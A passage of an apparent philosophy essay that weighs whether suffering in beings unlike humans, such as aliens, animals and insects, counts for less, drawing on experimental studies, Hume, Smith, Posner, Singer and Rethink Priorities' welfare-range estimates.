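| Red blood | 10.9 |
| Two limbs instead of five | 10.1 |
| Hide when caught stealing | 9.7 |

Shared chemistry had some effect, but good eyesight had a larger one. The third experiment repeated the second with 390 people, with similar results. In this larger sample, the position of the eyes also had a reliable effect, so appearance has some influence.

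Beliefs about consciousness seem to explain nearly all of this. In the second and third experiments, the more a feature raised consciousness ratings, the more it raised willingness to save. The correlation was 0.99 without the mirror and hiding features, and about 0.7 with them. People who saved the aliens with humanlike DNA also rated them as more conscious, while people who saved the other group rated the two groups as equally conscious.

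But a correlation doesn't show that the beliefs caused the choices. People may have chosen first and adjusted their ratings to match, or a religious conviction may have influenced both. Mazor and colleagues therefore ran a further test with 502 people. The fire trapped ten red-blooded, ten yellow-blooded and eleven green-blooded aliens, from three species that differed only in the colour of their blood. The researchers told half the participants that all three species were equally conscious and experienced the world in exactly the same way. They told the other half only that the blood was the same temperature.

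If people favour red blood because they take it as a sign of consciousness, the first half should have stopped favouring it, but 29 of them saved the red-blooded aliens and only 4 saved the yellow-blooded ones. In the other half, 23 people chose red. According to the paper's abstract, beliefs about consciousness "partly explain" the moral significance of biological similarity, but the researchers acknowledge that the one direct test found no evidence of this.

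So few people chose red that that test could have detected only a large difference between the two halves, and a preference for red over yellow would produce the same result. More notably, 445 of the 502 people saved the green-blooded aliens, whose only advantage was that there was one more of them, so most people gave less weight to similar blood than to one extra life.

All these choices were about hypothetical deaths, and McMahan's transplant case showed that judgments about killing may be a poor guide to judgments about pain. The aliens were also rather like us, since every species had two eyes and hand-like limbs and ate berries. People might respond differently to a creature with no recognisable body. Because both groups were aliens, nobody had to choose between an alien and a human.

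### Humans against their equals

*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) included humans in the choice, in six studies with 2,217 participants. In one study, 250 American adults read about chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans who had the same mental abilities and could feel pain and suffer equally. They then considered a human and a chimpanzee with the same deadly disease and only enough medicine for one. Between 77% and 78% favoured the human, and about a fifth thought it equally right to save either. Even when the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, 66% favoured the human. The pattern was the same when the researchers excluded participants who had rated the chimpanzees' capacity for suffering lower than the humans'.

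So most people have reasons for putting humans first beyond the belief that animals feel less. But a chimpanzee is both less like us than another human and outside our species, so this study can't separate the similarity view from the own-kind view. Two of the other studies separate them better.

In the first experiment, participants chose whether to help a human or a non-human with the same abilities, which was a monkey for some participants and an alien for others. About 82% put the human before the monkey, but only 63% put the human before the alien. Resemblance to humans doesn't predict this difference, since participants rated monkeys and aliens as about equally humanlike, at 46 and 45 out of 100, and only the monkeys are related to us. Caviola and colleagues tentatively suggest that people have a particular bias against animals.

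In the second study, the rescuer was either a human or an alien. When a human had to choose between saving a human and an equally intelligent alien, 56% of participants said the rescuer should save the human, and 43% said the rescuer should flip a coin. When the rescuer was an alien of the same species as the one in danger, 40% said it should save its fellow alien, and only 14% said it should save the human. Many people therefore accept something like Nozick's principle that Martians may favour Martians, though more participants thought that humans should favour humans than that aliens should favour aliens.

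Children favour humans over monkeys less strongly than adults do. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports two newer studies in which American and Spanish participants were told a story about magical snow that had made some humans and monkeys very clever and others less so. All of them could feel emotions and physical pain equally. Participants then chose whether to save a human or a monkey on separate sinking boats. Saving the human scored −1, saving the monkey +1 and "can't decide" 0. When both were clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children aged six to ten averaged −0.14. The Spanish averages were −0.60 for adults and −0.18 for children.

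The Spanish participants also chose between one human and five monkeys. When all were equally clever, adults leaned slightly towards the monkeys, with an average of 0.16. This is far from the absolute priority for humans that some versions of the own-kind view require. But the researchers also cite earlier work in which most adults would save one human over a hundred dogs, so how people weigh humans against animals seems to depend heavily on the animal and on how the question describes it.

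*The development of humans' moral views of other animals*, a review by McGuire, Piazza and colleagues (2026), reports that children seem to take a more inclusive view of animals than adults do. Adults might have learned something that children haven't, but they have also had more time to get used to eating animals.

### Can the origin of an intuition discredit it?

Suppose Pam comes home after a night out and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. She then remembers that she has eaten mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials. There could still be a kangaroo in the kitchen, but seeing one no longer gives her a good reason to think so. The example comes from Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, who makes the same move against the intuition that humans matter more. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, gives its general form, which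 is roughly:

1. Some process explains our intuition that a moral claim is true.
2. That process isn't a good guide to whether the claim is true.
3. So the intuition doesn't justify us in believing the claim.

One candidate for the process is kin selection, in which evolution favours helping relatives because they carry many of the same genes. Our ancestors may have relied on likeness as a rough sign of kinship. A preference for similar creatures would then have spread whether or not dissimilar creatures' pain mattered less. Miralles and colleagues similarly suggest that humanlike features in other species trigger emotional responses that evolved for dealing with humans. They compare this to birds and mammals that adopt another species' young. If they are right, a scallop gets little sympathy because it doesn't trigger those responses, and our lack of sympathy isn't evidence of how much its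 pain would matter.

None of the experiments tests for kin selection, though. Kin selection also explains why we favour a cousin over a stranger better than it explains why we favour a stranger over a chimpanzee. Jaquet instead proposes tribalism, our evolved tendency to favour whatever group we belong to. In one experiment, researchers openly divided people into two groups at random and let them share out money. People gave their own group less when this left the other group further behind. Jaquet argues that tribalism evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth and has a terrible record, since it also produces racist beliefs. *The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) provides some evidence for this link. It found that people value some species less even after accounting for beliefs about intelligence and sentience, and suggests that similar mechanisms may underlie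 other prejudices.

Tribalism raises more doubt about the own-kind view than about the similarity view. People in the money experiment favoured their own group even though its members were no more like them than anyone else. Still, someone who feels an alien's pain matters less may be reacting to the alien as an outsider and mistaking that reaction for a judgment about likeness.

*A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on evolution. Jaquet argues that the belief that humans matter much more than animals comes largely from the discomfort of people who think it wrong to harm animals needlessly but eat them anyway. This resembles Huemer's suspicion about convenient curves, and it fits the finding that the preference for humans is stronger in adults. That finding doesn't rule out an evolved preference, though, because evolved traits can develop late.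 Hopster objects that nobody has shown meat-eating to be the main cause. Discomfort about eating meat also couldn't directly explain why anyone would favour red-blooded aliens over yellow-blooded ones.

In the experiments, many people still preferred similar beings after the researchers told them that the suffering was equal. This suggests that the preference doesn't come only from guesses about consciousness. If it did, people would be using resemblance only as evidence of suffering, which would give the similarity view no support and leave nothing to debunk. But they may not have fully believed that a chimpanzee suffers as much as a human, so doubt could explain part of the remaining preference.

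### Concern for all suffering evolved too

A supporter of the similarity view can reply that if an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit an intuition, it also discredits the intuitions behind the impartial view. Evolution presumably gave us empathy and a sense of fairness too, for reasons unrelated to moral truth. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people who seem fair attract partners for cooperation, and that cruelty to animals signals that a person may be dangerous to humans. Kind people may therefore have done well whether or not animal pain mattered morally.

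This is a good reply to the simplest version of the debunking argument. Jaquet distinguishes local arguments, which target particular moral beliefs, from global ones, which target all of them. A global argument would discredit the belief that pain matters at all, and every view about how to weigh it. He sets global arguments aside by assuming that some moral beliefs are justified. A critic who wants to discredit only one side therefore has to show that the process behind that side's intuition is especially unreliable.

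The record of tribalism gives the critic some support, because people on both sides agree that racist beliefs are false. Hopster adds that intuitions favouring our own species benefit those who have them whether or not they are true. The impartial view is harder to explain in this way. Appearing kind may bring rewards, but it doesn't require anyone to count a crab's pain equally with a human's, and doing so could put a person at a disadvantage. Empathy isn't a reliable guide either, if it leaves us indifferent to any animal without a familiar face. A defender of the impartial view does better to rely on Singer's principle than on empathy.

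The principle of equal consideration needs support too. Hopster discusses Kagan's point that Singer also relies on intuition when he treats the line between sentient and non-sentient beings as morally important. Hopster answers that values we already hold, such as fairness and non-discrimination, support equal consideration. This answer is reasonable, but people who think fairness applies only among humans, or among beings who can cooperate, won't accept it.

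A supporter of the similarity view could also say that she is stating a preference rather than a moral truth. She cares about minds like her own, knows that evolution may have made her that way, and sees no reason to change. The debunking argument doesn't apply to her because it concerns whether beliefs are justified. Many people share her preference, but that gives someone who cares about aliens no reason to adopt it.

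## The trade-off between torture of aliens and a small human pain

A bystander can stop the torture of an alien, which will otherwise last for weeks, or spare a human a brief, mild pain such as a pinprick, but not both. She knows for certain that the alien suffers and how badly, and she has no ties to either of them. The alien can be as unlike us as we can imagine.

When a human and an alien are in equal pain, a preference for the human might only be a tie-breaker. In this trade-off, the alien's suffering is thousands of times worse, so anyone who helps the human is giving the alien's suffering almost no weight.

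### Hume's finger and Smith's earthquake

Comparisons between a trivial harm and a disaster go back at least to the eighteenth century. In the *Treatise* section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume writes that it is not irrational to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He thought a preference could be unreasonable only if it involved a false belief about what exists or about how to get what one wants, and a man who would let the world end to save his finger may have no such belief.

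Hume adds that it wouldn't be irrational either to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger "the least uneasiness", so he isn't defending selfishness. Reason, as he understood it, favours neither the human nor the alien. He also thought that we judge people morally by our feelings, corrected for the bias of our own position, and by that standard we can condemn someone who would let the world be destroyed to avoid a scratch. A supporter of the similarity view can use the passage to show that her preference isn't irrational, but not to show that it is right.

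Adam Smith, Hume's friend, told a similar story in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He imagined a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man expresses his sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, perhaps considers the effects on trade, and then goes back to his business or amusements. He would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but he would sleep soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people, provided he had never seen them.

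Smith then asks whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and answers that the world has never produced such a villain. He thought "reason, principle, conscience" stops people from making this trade, rather than kindness, which he called a "feeble spark". If he was right, how strongly we feel about a harm is a poor guide to how much we think it matters. The bystander might lose more sleep over her own pinprick than over the alien's torture and still believe she ought to stop the torture.

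Smith may have been too confident about how people behave. AdamSmithWorks' *Wash Your Hands. Stop an Earthquake* (2020) quotes the passage early in the Covid pandemic, when governments were asking healthy people to stay at home to protect strangers. The writer expected people to make the sacrifice, but an hour after the governor announced the closure of bars and restaurants, the writer had heard some looking for ways around it. However, going to a bar only adds to a risk, while Smith's man would be choosing certain deaths. Smith's victims were also human, so his story is about distance, not unfamiliar minds.

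### Posner's dog

The American judge Richard Posner replaces the distant humans with an animal. In *Animal Rights Debate between Peter Singer & Richard Posner* (2001), an exchange of letters in the magazine Slate, he describes a dog that is about to bite a human infant. The only way to prevent the bite is to hurt the dog more than the bite would hurt the infant. Posner argues that Singer would have to let the dog bite, whereas any normal person would think it monstrous to spare the dog. He feels no need to defend this reaction, which he considers deeper than any reason for or against it.

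Singer replied by questioning the reaction. He pointed out that defenders of laws against homosexuality had once appealed to ordinary people's moral instincts, and that such instincts probably have evolutionary roots. He would give up an instinct that conflicted with a good argument. He also asked how Posner could argue against racism in a deeply racist society. Posner answered that he would expose the false beliefs behind the racism. If it rested on material interest instead, he thought argument would fail, as it had failed to end American slavery before the Civil War.

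Posner wrote that ethical argument "is and should be powerless against tenacious moral instincts". Singer objected to "should be", since any reason Posner gave for it would itself be an ethical argument. That is a good point, but it doesn't show that we should let the dog bite. A defender of the impartial view can say that a bite may frighten or scar a child for years, or that the dog is the attacker. But if we set those considerations aside and compare only the pain, she has to say we should spare the dog, which counts against her view for anyone who shares Posner's reaction.

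But protecting the infant requires only a modest discount on the dog's pain. If the dog's pain is twice as bad as the infant's, anyone who gives it less than half weight will protect the infant. Posner accepts that we should make some sacrifices to reduce animal suffering, and he is willing to drop the claim that humans are *infinitely* more valuable than animals. He could consistently hurt the dog to spare the infant and also allow a human pinprick to stop the alien's torture. His rule might even require stopping the torture. If people have a tenacious instinct that weeks of torture matter more than a pinprick, then on his view they shouldn't give it up because of a theory about similarity.

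### The numbers

Let the human's pain, a pinprick that hurts for ten seconds, be 1 unit and the alien's torture 10,000. The second figure is cautious, because 28 hours of pain no worse than a pinprick would already come to about 10,000 units, and the torture lasts longer and hurts far more.

Suppose the alien has a similarity of 0.1. Under the proportional weight function, *w* = *s*, its torture weighs 1,000 times as much as the pinprick, and the bystander should stop the torture. If *w* = *s*^4, the two weigh the same. If *w* = *s*^5, the torture weighs a tenth as much as the pinprick, and the bystander should help the human.

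| Weight function | Weight of the torture when *s* = 0.1 | The human comes first when *s* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight (*w* = 1) | 10,000 | never |
| *w* = *s* | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| *w* = *s*^4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| *w* = *s*^5 | 0.1 | about 0.16 |
| Threshold at 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Under the proportional function, the human's pinprick outweighs the alien's torture only when the alien's similarity is below 1/10,000. At a similarity of 1/20,000, for example, the torture weighs half as much as the pinprick. The low threshold doesn't make the function safe, because we can imagine an alien as different from us as we like.

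Making the torture worse only moves the crossing point. If the torture is *T* times as bad as the pinprick and *w* = *s*^*k*, the human comes first whenever

*s* < *T*^(−1/*k*)

Under the proportional function, however large *T* is, there is some similarity above zero at which the small human pain outweighs the torture. For example, if the torture is 10 million units and the human pain is one unit, the human pain counts for more once *s* falls below one in 10 million.

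A supporter of the similarity view could avoid this by setting a minimum weight for all suffering. If the minimum is 0.01, the alien's torture always counts for at least 100. She could justify the minimum by saying that suffering counts for something however strange the sufferer is, but she would then be accepting part of the impartial view.

She could also say that an alien that suffers can't be completely unlike us, because it shares our capacity to suffer. If that capacity makes up 1% of similarity, *s* can't fall below 0.01. This is a better reply, since it derives the floor from similarity itself. It works for the proportional function, but under the fourth power a similarity of 0.01 gives the torture a weight of only 0.00000001. She would also have to explain why the capacity to suffer makes up so little of a score that determines how much suffering matters.

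### Weights that someone has proposed

A critic has raised a very similar case in response to Hendrycks (2026). *Eigenism* proposes that an agent should evaluate an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how connected each of them is to the agent's own pattern of information. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, designed the theory partly for AI systems, which people can copy and merge, but he also applies it to humans.

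The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* calculates that his estimates imply you matter about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger and 1.2 quadrillion times as much as a chicken. It concludes that, under these estimates, stubbing your toe would be much worse than a million chickens being tortured to death.

The same result arises between humans. If a stubbed toe is 1 unit of pain and torture is 10,000, the torture of one foreign stranger would weigh about 0.00000003 times as much as your stubbed toe. Hendrycks describes the estimates as illustrative, so it would be unfair to hold him to them. But a theory of this kind needs some numbers, and whoever chooses them has to check what they imply about torture.

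The post also describes two alien species that are alike in every way that seems to matter, including their capacity for pleasure and pain, except that one has a more humanlike brain. On Hendrycks's theory, we should care more about that species, even if the two had identical mental lives. Neither species is our own, so the example tests likeness alone. A supporter could accept this more easily than the torture case, because a slight preference between equals does little harm, while in the torture case the preference would have to outweigh an enormous difference in suffering.

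### What each position has to answer

On the impartial view, the bystander should clearly stop the torture, which is 10,000 times as bad as the human pain. But the case gives this view only limited support, because someone who counts alien suffering at a hundredth of the weight of human suffering would still count the torture as 100 times as bad and make the same choice. The intuition that we should stop the torture implies only that the weight is above 1/10,000.

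Kagan and McMahan give more weight to the suffering of beings with higher moral status. If the alien is self-conscious and rational, it has the same status as the human, and they agree with the impartial view. If it isn't, the pinprick would take priority only if the human's status multiplied its importance by more than 10,000, whereas the multiplier in McMahan's example is 2.

McMahan also considers whether status might add to the importance of a pain instead of multiplying it. If being a person added a fixed 20,000 units to any pain, however slight, every human pinprick would absurdly outweigh the torture. McMahan rejects a fixed addition because he thinks the reason that comes from status must grow with the badness of the suffering, so status would add very little to the importance of a pinprick.

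A supporter of the own-kind view has to help the human only if she gives humans absolute priority or a multiplier above 10,000.

Many supporters of this view also limit what we may do to outsiders. A limit on *causing* harm doesn't decide the case, because the bystander isn't torturing anyone. The limit would also have to forbid leaving an outsider in agony to spare one of our own a trivial pain. We already accept a similar limit on favouring family. A mother may rescue her own son first, but hardly anyone would excuse her for leaving a stranger's child in a burning car while she put a plaster on her son's knee.

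A relativist, who thinks that moral truth depends on a standpoint, can stop the torture without hesitation if her own standpoint gives concern for aliens a weight above one part in 10,000. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, commenters suggest that humans care a little about cows getting what cows want, but that this kindness depends on so many accidents that aliens may have only a 5% chance of being kind. If so, the relativist can't expect the aliens to do the same for her, but her concern for them doesn't depend on that. She still can't say that a person with no concern for aliens has overlooked a moral fact that holds from every standpoint.

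Finally, someone who believes that only neurons can produce pain will say the case is impossible. We can then suppose that the alien has neurons, arranged differently from those in any brain on Earth, and ask the same question.

If we should stop the torture, we should reject absolute priority for one's own kind, any view on which the weight of suffering falls towards zero as similarity decreases, and any similarity threshold that excludes some beings that suffer. We can still hold that similarity affects the weight of suffering, provided the minimum weight is high enough. Moderate versions of the own-kind view and of Kagan's hierarchy are also compatible with stopping the torture. Relativism about moral truth is compatible too, because the case concerns how much weight to give suffering, not what makes the answer true.

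### When the aliens choose

Suppose an alien bystander can either end weeks of torture for a human or spare another alien a pinprick. If the human has a similarity of 0.1 to the bystander, and the bystander weights suffering by the fifth power of similarity, it gives the human's torture a weight of 0.00001 and helps its fellow alien.

This doesn't show that the similarity view is inconsistent. "Everyone should weight suffering by its likeness to their own" is a single rule, and humans and aliens can both follow it. They will then want different things, as two parents do when each wants the last place in a lifeboat for their own child. Posner accepts this outcome cheerfully for the preference for one's own kind: "If we were cats we would put cats first". (He says he is reporting a fact about us and not justifying it.)

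The two sides contradict each other only if each also claims that the other's pain is less bad no matter who is judging. The human would then claim that the alien's torture is less bad than a human pinprick, and the alien would deny it. To avoid this, a supporter has to present her weights as a guide to what she should do, not as a measure of how bad each pain is.

The reversed case still makes the view harder to accept. If the tortured human holds this view, she can beg the alien bystander for help, but she can't say the alien was wrong to ignore her, because it followed her own rule. Most of us would want to say that it acted wrongly.

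The forum post *The Ethical Status of Nonhuman Animals* calls for an ethical system that is "blind to the facts of who I am". It rejects the claim that humans are special because no non-human could be expected to agree. That reason is not enough, since people can reject true claims out of stubbornness or ignorance. But aliens could know everything about human pain, accept the similarity view, and still rank our torture below a pinprick to one of their own. This is a problem for anyone who hoped the view's weights would show how much a pain matters.

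Both species also have a selfish reason to give up the rule. Suppose a human bystander faces the original choice once and an alien bystander faces the reversed choice once. Each species suffers 10,000 units of torture if both bystanders use the fifth power, but only a pinprick if both stop the torture. So two species that cared nothing for each other would still do better to agree to stop each other's torture, provided each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

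*Gorgons Visit Earth*, a post on the pro-animal-research website Speaking of Research, makes a similar appeal to reciprocity. The Gorgons are aliens so advanced that our cities look like ant mounds to them, and they are debating whether to experiment on us. The post argues that if they have a morality, they will recognise us as fellow moral agents and leave us alone. If they have none, it makes no sense to ask what they would think permissible. In the comments, Robert C. Jones objects that moral agency seems to come in degrees, as it does in children, so the Gorgons might have more of it than we do. The author replies that a being that understands moral rules and fully controls its actions can't be any more of a moral agent.

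Even if the argument is right, reciprocity directly protects only those who can reciprocate. An alien with a mind as simple as a mouse's can't make an agreement, and neither can a human baby. Clever species might agree to protect such creatures, but they would need a reason other than reciprocity.

### What else could explain the intuition

Most people would probably stop the torture. Their choice is good evidence about the weight of unfamiliar suffering only if nothing else explains it.

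People may doubt that such a strange creature suffers, even when they are told that it certainly does. This doubt would make them less willing to help the alien, so it can't explain why people help it, but it might explain why a few help the human instead. Those few would need to be very doubtful, because even with a 1% chance that the alien felt anything, its expected suffering would be 100 times the human's.

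A more serious difficulty is that the word "torture" makes us think of screaming and begging, so we may picture an alien much more like us than the one described. If the imagined alien has a similarity of 0.8, its torture weighs about 3,300 even when similarity is raised to the fifth power, and a supporter of the similarity view would stop it too. She can fairly say that our intuition is about this more humanlike alien rather than the one described.

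One test is to imagine a silent, motionless alien that looks like a sheet of moss and whose agony shows only as a change in the salts it gives off. Many people will feel less urgency about helping it. They may give its suffering less weight or find it harder to believe in. Or they may be like Smith's European, who felt little about the earthquake but still thought the deaths mattered. People can't easily tell which explanation is right by examining their own reactions. The intuition is therefore weaker for very strange aliens, on which the argument depends, than for aliens we can easily picture in pain.

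Torture also implies a torturer, so we may be reacting to cruelty as well as to suffering. The same problem affects a story by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, which Spelman retells. A car accident damages a gland in Fred's brain, and he can no longer enjoy chocolate. The only way to get the hormone he needs is to torture and kill puppies. Norcross uses the story to argue against eating factory-farmed meat, and most readers will agree that Fred may not do this for chocolate. But Fred would be causing the suffering, and puppies are easy to love. A reader could condemn him and still deny that we must give up a small pleasure to rescue a less lovable creature from someone else.

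Suppose a disease instead of a torturer causes the alien the same agony, and the bystander has one dose of a drug that will either cure the alien or numb the human's pinprick. Giving the drug to the alien still seems clearly right, so our dislike of cruelty can't be the whole explanation.

The alien case at least avoids the bias Singer warns about in Nautilus, because people don't eat aliens and so have no such habit to defend.

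### Accepting the harsh verdict

Someone could accept that we should spare the human the pinprick without denying that the alien is in agony. She can say that she cares about minds like her own, and that her intuitions about minds so far outside human experience aren't very reliable.

*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* considers a related view, on which a being is conscious to the extent that its mind resembles one's own. The paper says this view leads to some "moral egotism", and to treating someone in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than a fellow American. The author is very reluctant to accept either conclusion, but is consoled that most humans are so alike that the effects would be negligible, and finds these conclusions easier to accept than some of the alternatives.

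How reassuring this is depends on the weight function. Under the proportional function, a human with a similarity of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9, but the pinprick takes priority over the torture only for aliens with a similarity below 1/10,000. For it to take priority when the alien's similarity is 0.1, the function must raise similarity to a power greater than 4, which gives the human at 0.9 a weight below 0.66. So dismissing moderately strange aliens also means discounting a good many people.

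A supporter of a steep function might answer that every theory has some unwelcome implications. The impartial view requires us to let Posner's dog bite the infant, and it may require large sacrifices for huge numbers of tiny minds. Compared with that, a harsh verdict about a creature that nobody has met could seem acceptable. This is a sensible way to compare theories, but she doesn't need to accept such a harsh verdict. Someone who gives both dogs and aliens a weight of 1/100 can protect the infant and also stop the torture. The weight of 1/100 is hard to justify, but no harder than the steep function's power of 5.

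So someone who accepts the harsh verdict that a small human pain matters more than the torture of an alien can't easily justify it by the other problems it solves. She may still accept it because the alien's agony doesn't move her. We can point out that she wants her own pinpricks to stop because they hurt, and that the torture hurts ten thousand times as much. If she replies that she cares about pain only in minds like her own, Hume would not call her unreasonable. But she would have no argument against an alien that left her in agony for the same reason.

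## Comparing and adding suffering across very different minds

Comparing the suffering of all animals with that of all humans requires adding it up across creatures, unlike comparing one alien with one human. Most animals are small, and there are a great many of them. If equal suffering counts equally and adds up across creatures, theirs could matter far more in total than ours. This may be the hardest consequence of the impartial view to accept.

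### Insects against humanity

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reach this result from two premises. One, which classical utilitarians commonly accept, is that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. The other is that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity, which they consider a reasonable scientific view. There are about 10^19 insects, so their combined capacity, measured in humans, is

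10^19 × 10^−6 = 10^13

That is equivalent to 10 trillion humans, over a thousand times the roughly 8 billion alive today. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a citizens' panel that gives each species seats in proportion to its numbers, its degree of sentience and the chance that it is sentient. Even if insects have only a 10% chance of being sentient, they get about a hundred seats for every human one.

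They also describe a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. At a millionth each, the ants have the capacity of ten humans, so the premises seem to favour saving the ants. But this depends on whether the millionth is an ant's capacity at a given moment or over its whole life. If it is the capacity at a given moment, and each ant has a year left to live while your neighbour has forty, the ants together would lose a quarter as much as your neighbour. A colony of a hundred million ants would lose more than your neighbour, so the premises would again favour saving the ants.

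In a draft of *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) took no stand on whether to accept such conclusions or reject a premise that leads to them. In the published version, they say they are "of two minds". One of them is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve the priority it usually gets, while the other would rather replace or qualify the principles.

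The impartial view doesn't lead to this result by itself, because it doesn't determine how much an insect can suffer or whether we should add suffering up. It also doesn't imply that an ant's life matters as much as a human's. The philosopher Jeff Sebo takes that stronger idea seriously in *The Moral Circle*. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that it would mean saving two ants instead of a human stranger.

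Sebo accepts what he calls the "rebugnant conclusion": if a population of ants would have more pleasure in total than a population of humans, we should choose the ants, other things being equal. But he thinks other things often aren't equal, because so many insects die young that it may be hard to give them good lives on balance, and because we usually know better how to help a person nearby. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find his practical advice too mild for his principles. They write that if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, his advice is like telling a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often.

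Sebo's practical reasons are better than this comparison makes them seem. A choice should depend on how much suffering each option would prevent, and we could know that insects have the capacity of 10 trillion humans without knowing how to prevent a single insect's pain. But if someone found a cheap way to spare billions of farmed insects a painful death, they would have to decide whether to spend money on it that could save a human life.

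People who reject the impartial view can face the same problem. Humanity outweighs the insects in this calculation only if each unit of insect suffering has a weight below about 1/1,250. A weight of 1/100 was low enough to protect Posner's infant from the dog and high enough to stop the alien's torture, but it would leave the insects ahead by about twelve to one.

### Estimating welfare ranges

The millionth in the insect calculation is only an illustration, but Rethink Priorities has tried to estimate such numbers from evidence. It compares species by their welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states a being can experience. If humans range from −50 to 50 and chickens from −5 to 5, chickens have a tenth of our range.

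Suppose these numbers are right, and that on average a hen in a conventional cage is half as badly off as a hen can be, and a cage-free hen a quarter as badly off as a hen can be. Moving a hen out of the cage would then raise her from −2.5 to −1.25. That gain of 1.25 is one fortieth of the 50 points between a human's neutral point and full health. So keeping forty hens cage-free instead of caged for a year would do as much good as giving one person an extra year of healthy life.

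Nobody can measure welfare ranges directly, so the researchers started from theories about what good and bad feelings are for, such as helping an animal to learn or to compare its options. They searched the scientific literature on 11 farmed species for more than 90 traits that might show how richly an animal can feel. They combined the results in several models and adjusted them for the chance that the animal is sentient and for how fast it may experience time. The table shows the figures they published in January 2023, converted to percentages of the human range.

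| Species | Median | From the 5th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 51.5% | 0.5% to 103.1% |
| Chickens | 33.2% | 0.2% to 86.9% |
| Octopuses | 21.3% | 0.4% to 147.1% |
| Carp | 8.9% | 0% to 56.8% |
| Bees | 7.1% | 0% to 46.1% |
| Salmon | 5.6% | 0% to 51.3% |
| Crayfish | 3.8% | 0% to 49.1% |
| Shrimp | 3.1% | 0% to 114.9% |
| Crabs | 2.3% | 0% to 41.4% |
| Black soldier flies | 1.3% | 0% to 19.6% |
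| Silkworms | 0.2% | 0% to 7.3% |

The project later became a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by Bob Fischer, who announced it in *New Open Access Book*. Some of the book's figures are higher, including its figure for shrimp, which is 8% of the human range.

The median of 33.2% for chickens is an estimate of how intense a chicken's strongest feelings can be at a given moment, relative to a human's. A particular chicken may be feeling nothing very strong, so the figure doesn't mean that three chickens matter as much as one person. Still, the medians make the insect problem much worse. The lowest, for silkworms, is 2,000 times the millionth that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong assumed. If it held for all insects, together they would have about 2.5 million times humanity's capacity.

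The estimates have obvious weaknesses, many of which Rethink Priorities acknowledges. The models treat each trait as present or absent, although an animal can be better or worse at learning, for example. The literature review found few negative results, which may have pushed the estimates up. Bees also score higher than salmon, which the researchers find implausible. They kept the result because they saw no non-arbitrary way to correct it and worried about their own bias towards vertebrates.

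Critics also think the estimates give too little weight to brain size. A bee has about 1/86,000 as many neurons as a human, but the median estimate gives it about 1/14 of our range. Tomasik, who remains undecided, sets out arguments on both sides on his website, Reducing Suffering. The arguments for giving size more weight are that bigger brains do more things in parallel, and that the regions that produce pleasure are about a thousand times larger in humans than in rodents. The argument against is that a brain may judge a signal by comparing it with its other signals. More neural tissue may respond when Tomasik stubs his toe than when an electric shock kills a fruit fly, but to the fly the pain may be the most overwhelming thing in the world.

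The fly example shows that a small brain in pain may be unable to experience anything else. It doesn't show that the pain is as bad as ours would be if we felt nothing else, because a fly may experience little in total.

The blog post *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point* argues that large numbers of small animals can't settle our priorities without evidence that their welfare ranges aren't tiny. Derek Shiller replied in April 2026 that it is enough to start with a reasonable probability that the range isn't too small and to find no significant evidence against it. He considers it unreasonable to be confident that simple brains have much smaller ranges, since nobody has a good theory of how neurons produce welfare.

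He is right that ignorance doesn't justify confidence in a tiny number. But his starting assumption largely determines the answer. A 10% chance that an insect has a tenth of our range gives it an expected range of at least 1% of ours, even if every other possibility is close to zero. Multiplied by 10^19 insects, that 1% outweighs everything else.

### Counting one difference twice

An alien that felt terrible pain would score low on these measures if it had few of the traits the researchers chose. They chose traits that could indicate feeling according to theories developed mostly from humans and other familiar animals. They also treated missing data as evidence against sentience and for a bigger gap between the animal and us. Rethink Priorities suspects that carp and salmon score lower than pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied them much less.

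Resemblance to humans therefore affects the estimates, but only as evidence of how much a creature can feel. Someone who holds the impartial view can accept this, as long as they correct the estimates when they get better evidence. The researchers tried to limit bias. For example, they didn't score parental care by degree, because they expected any such scale to favour humans.

Fischer and Sebo (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, explain why the evidence gets worse as minds become less alike. Two people can rate their pain from 1 to 10, or say how much they would pay to stop it. Animals can't do this, but we share ancestors and much of our biology with them, while a silicon mind might share neither with us. Giving every being a scale from −1 to 1 assumes that the worst state is equally bad for all of them, which is what we are trying to find out. Fischer and Sebo are cautiously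 hopeful that researchers will develop better methods, and they note that even an unreliable comparison may be better than tossing a coin.

Applying a similarity discount on top of these estimates could count the same difference several times. The earlier formula, *p* × *s* × *w*, multiplies a pain's probability, badness and weight. Suppose someone thinks that a crab's simple nervous system makes it only 10% likely to feel an injury, and that any pain would be a tenth as bad as ours. The injury's expected badness is then 0.01. If they also set *w* at 0.1 because the nervous system is simple, the total falls to 0.001.

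The first two steps aren't double counting, because the same fact can be evidence about both whether the crab feels anything and how much it feels. The last step is a mistake if the person discounts the crab's pain because crabs feel less, since *s* already covers that. If they would still discount the pain after the scanner had shown that it was exactly as bad as a human's, they aren't making that mistake, but they would have to defend the discount on moral grounds.

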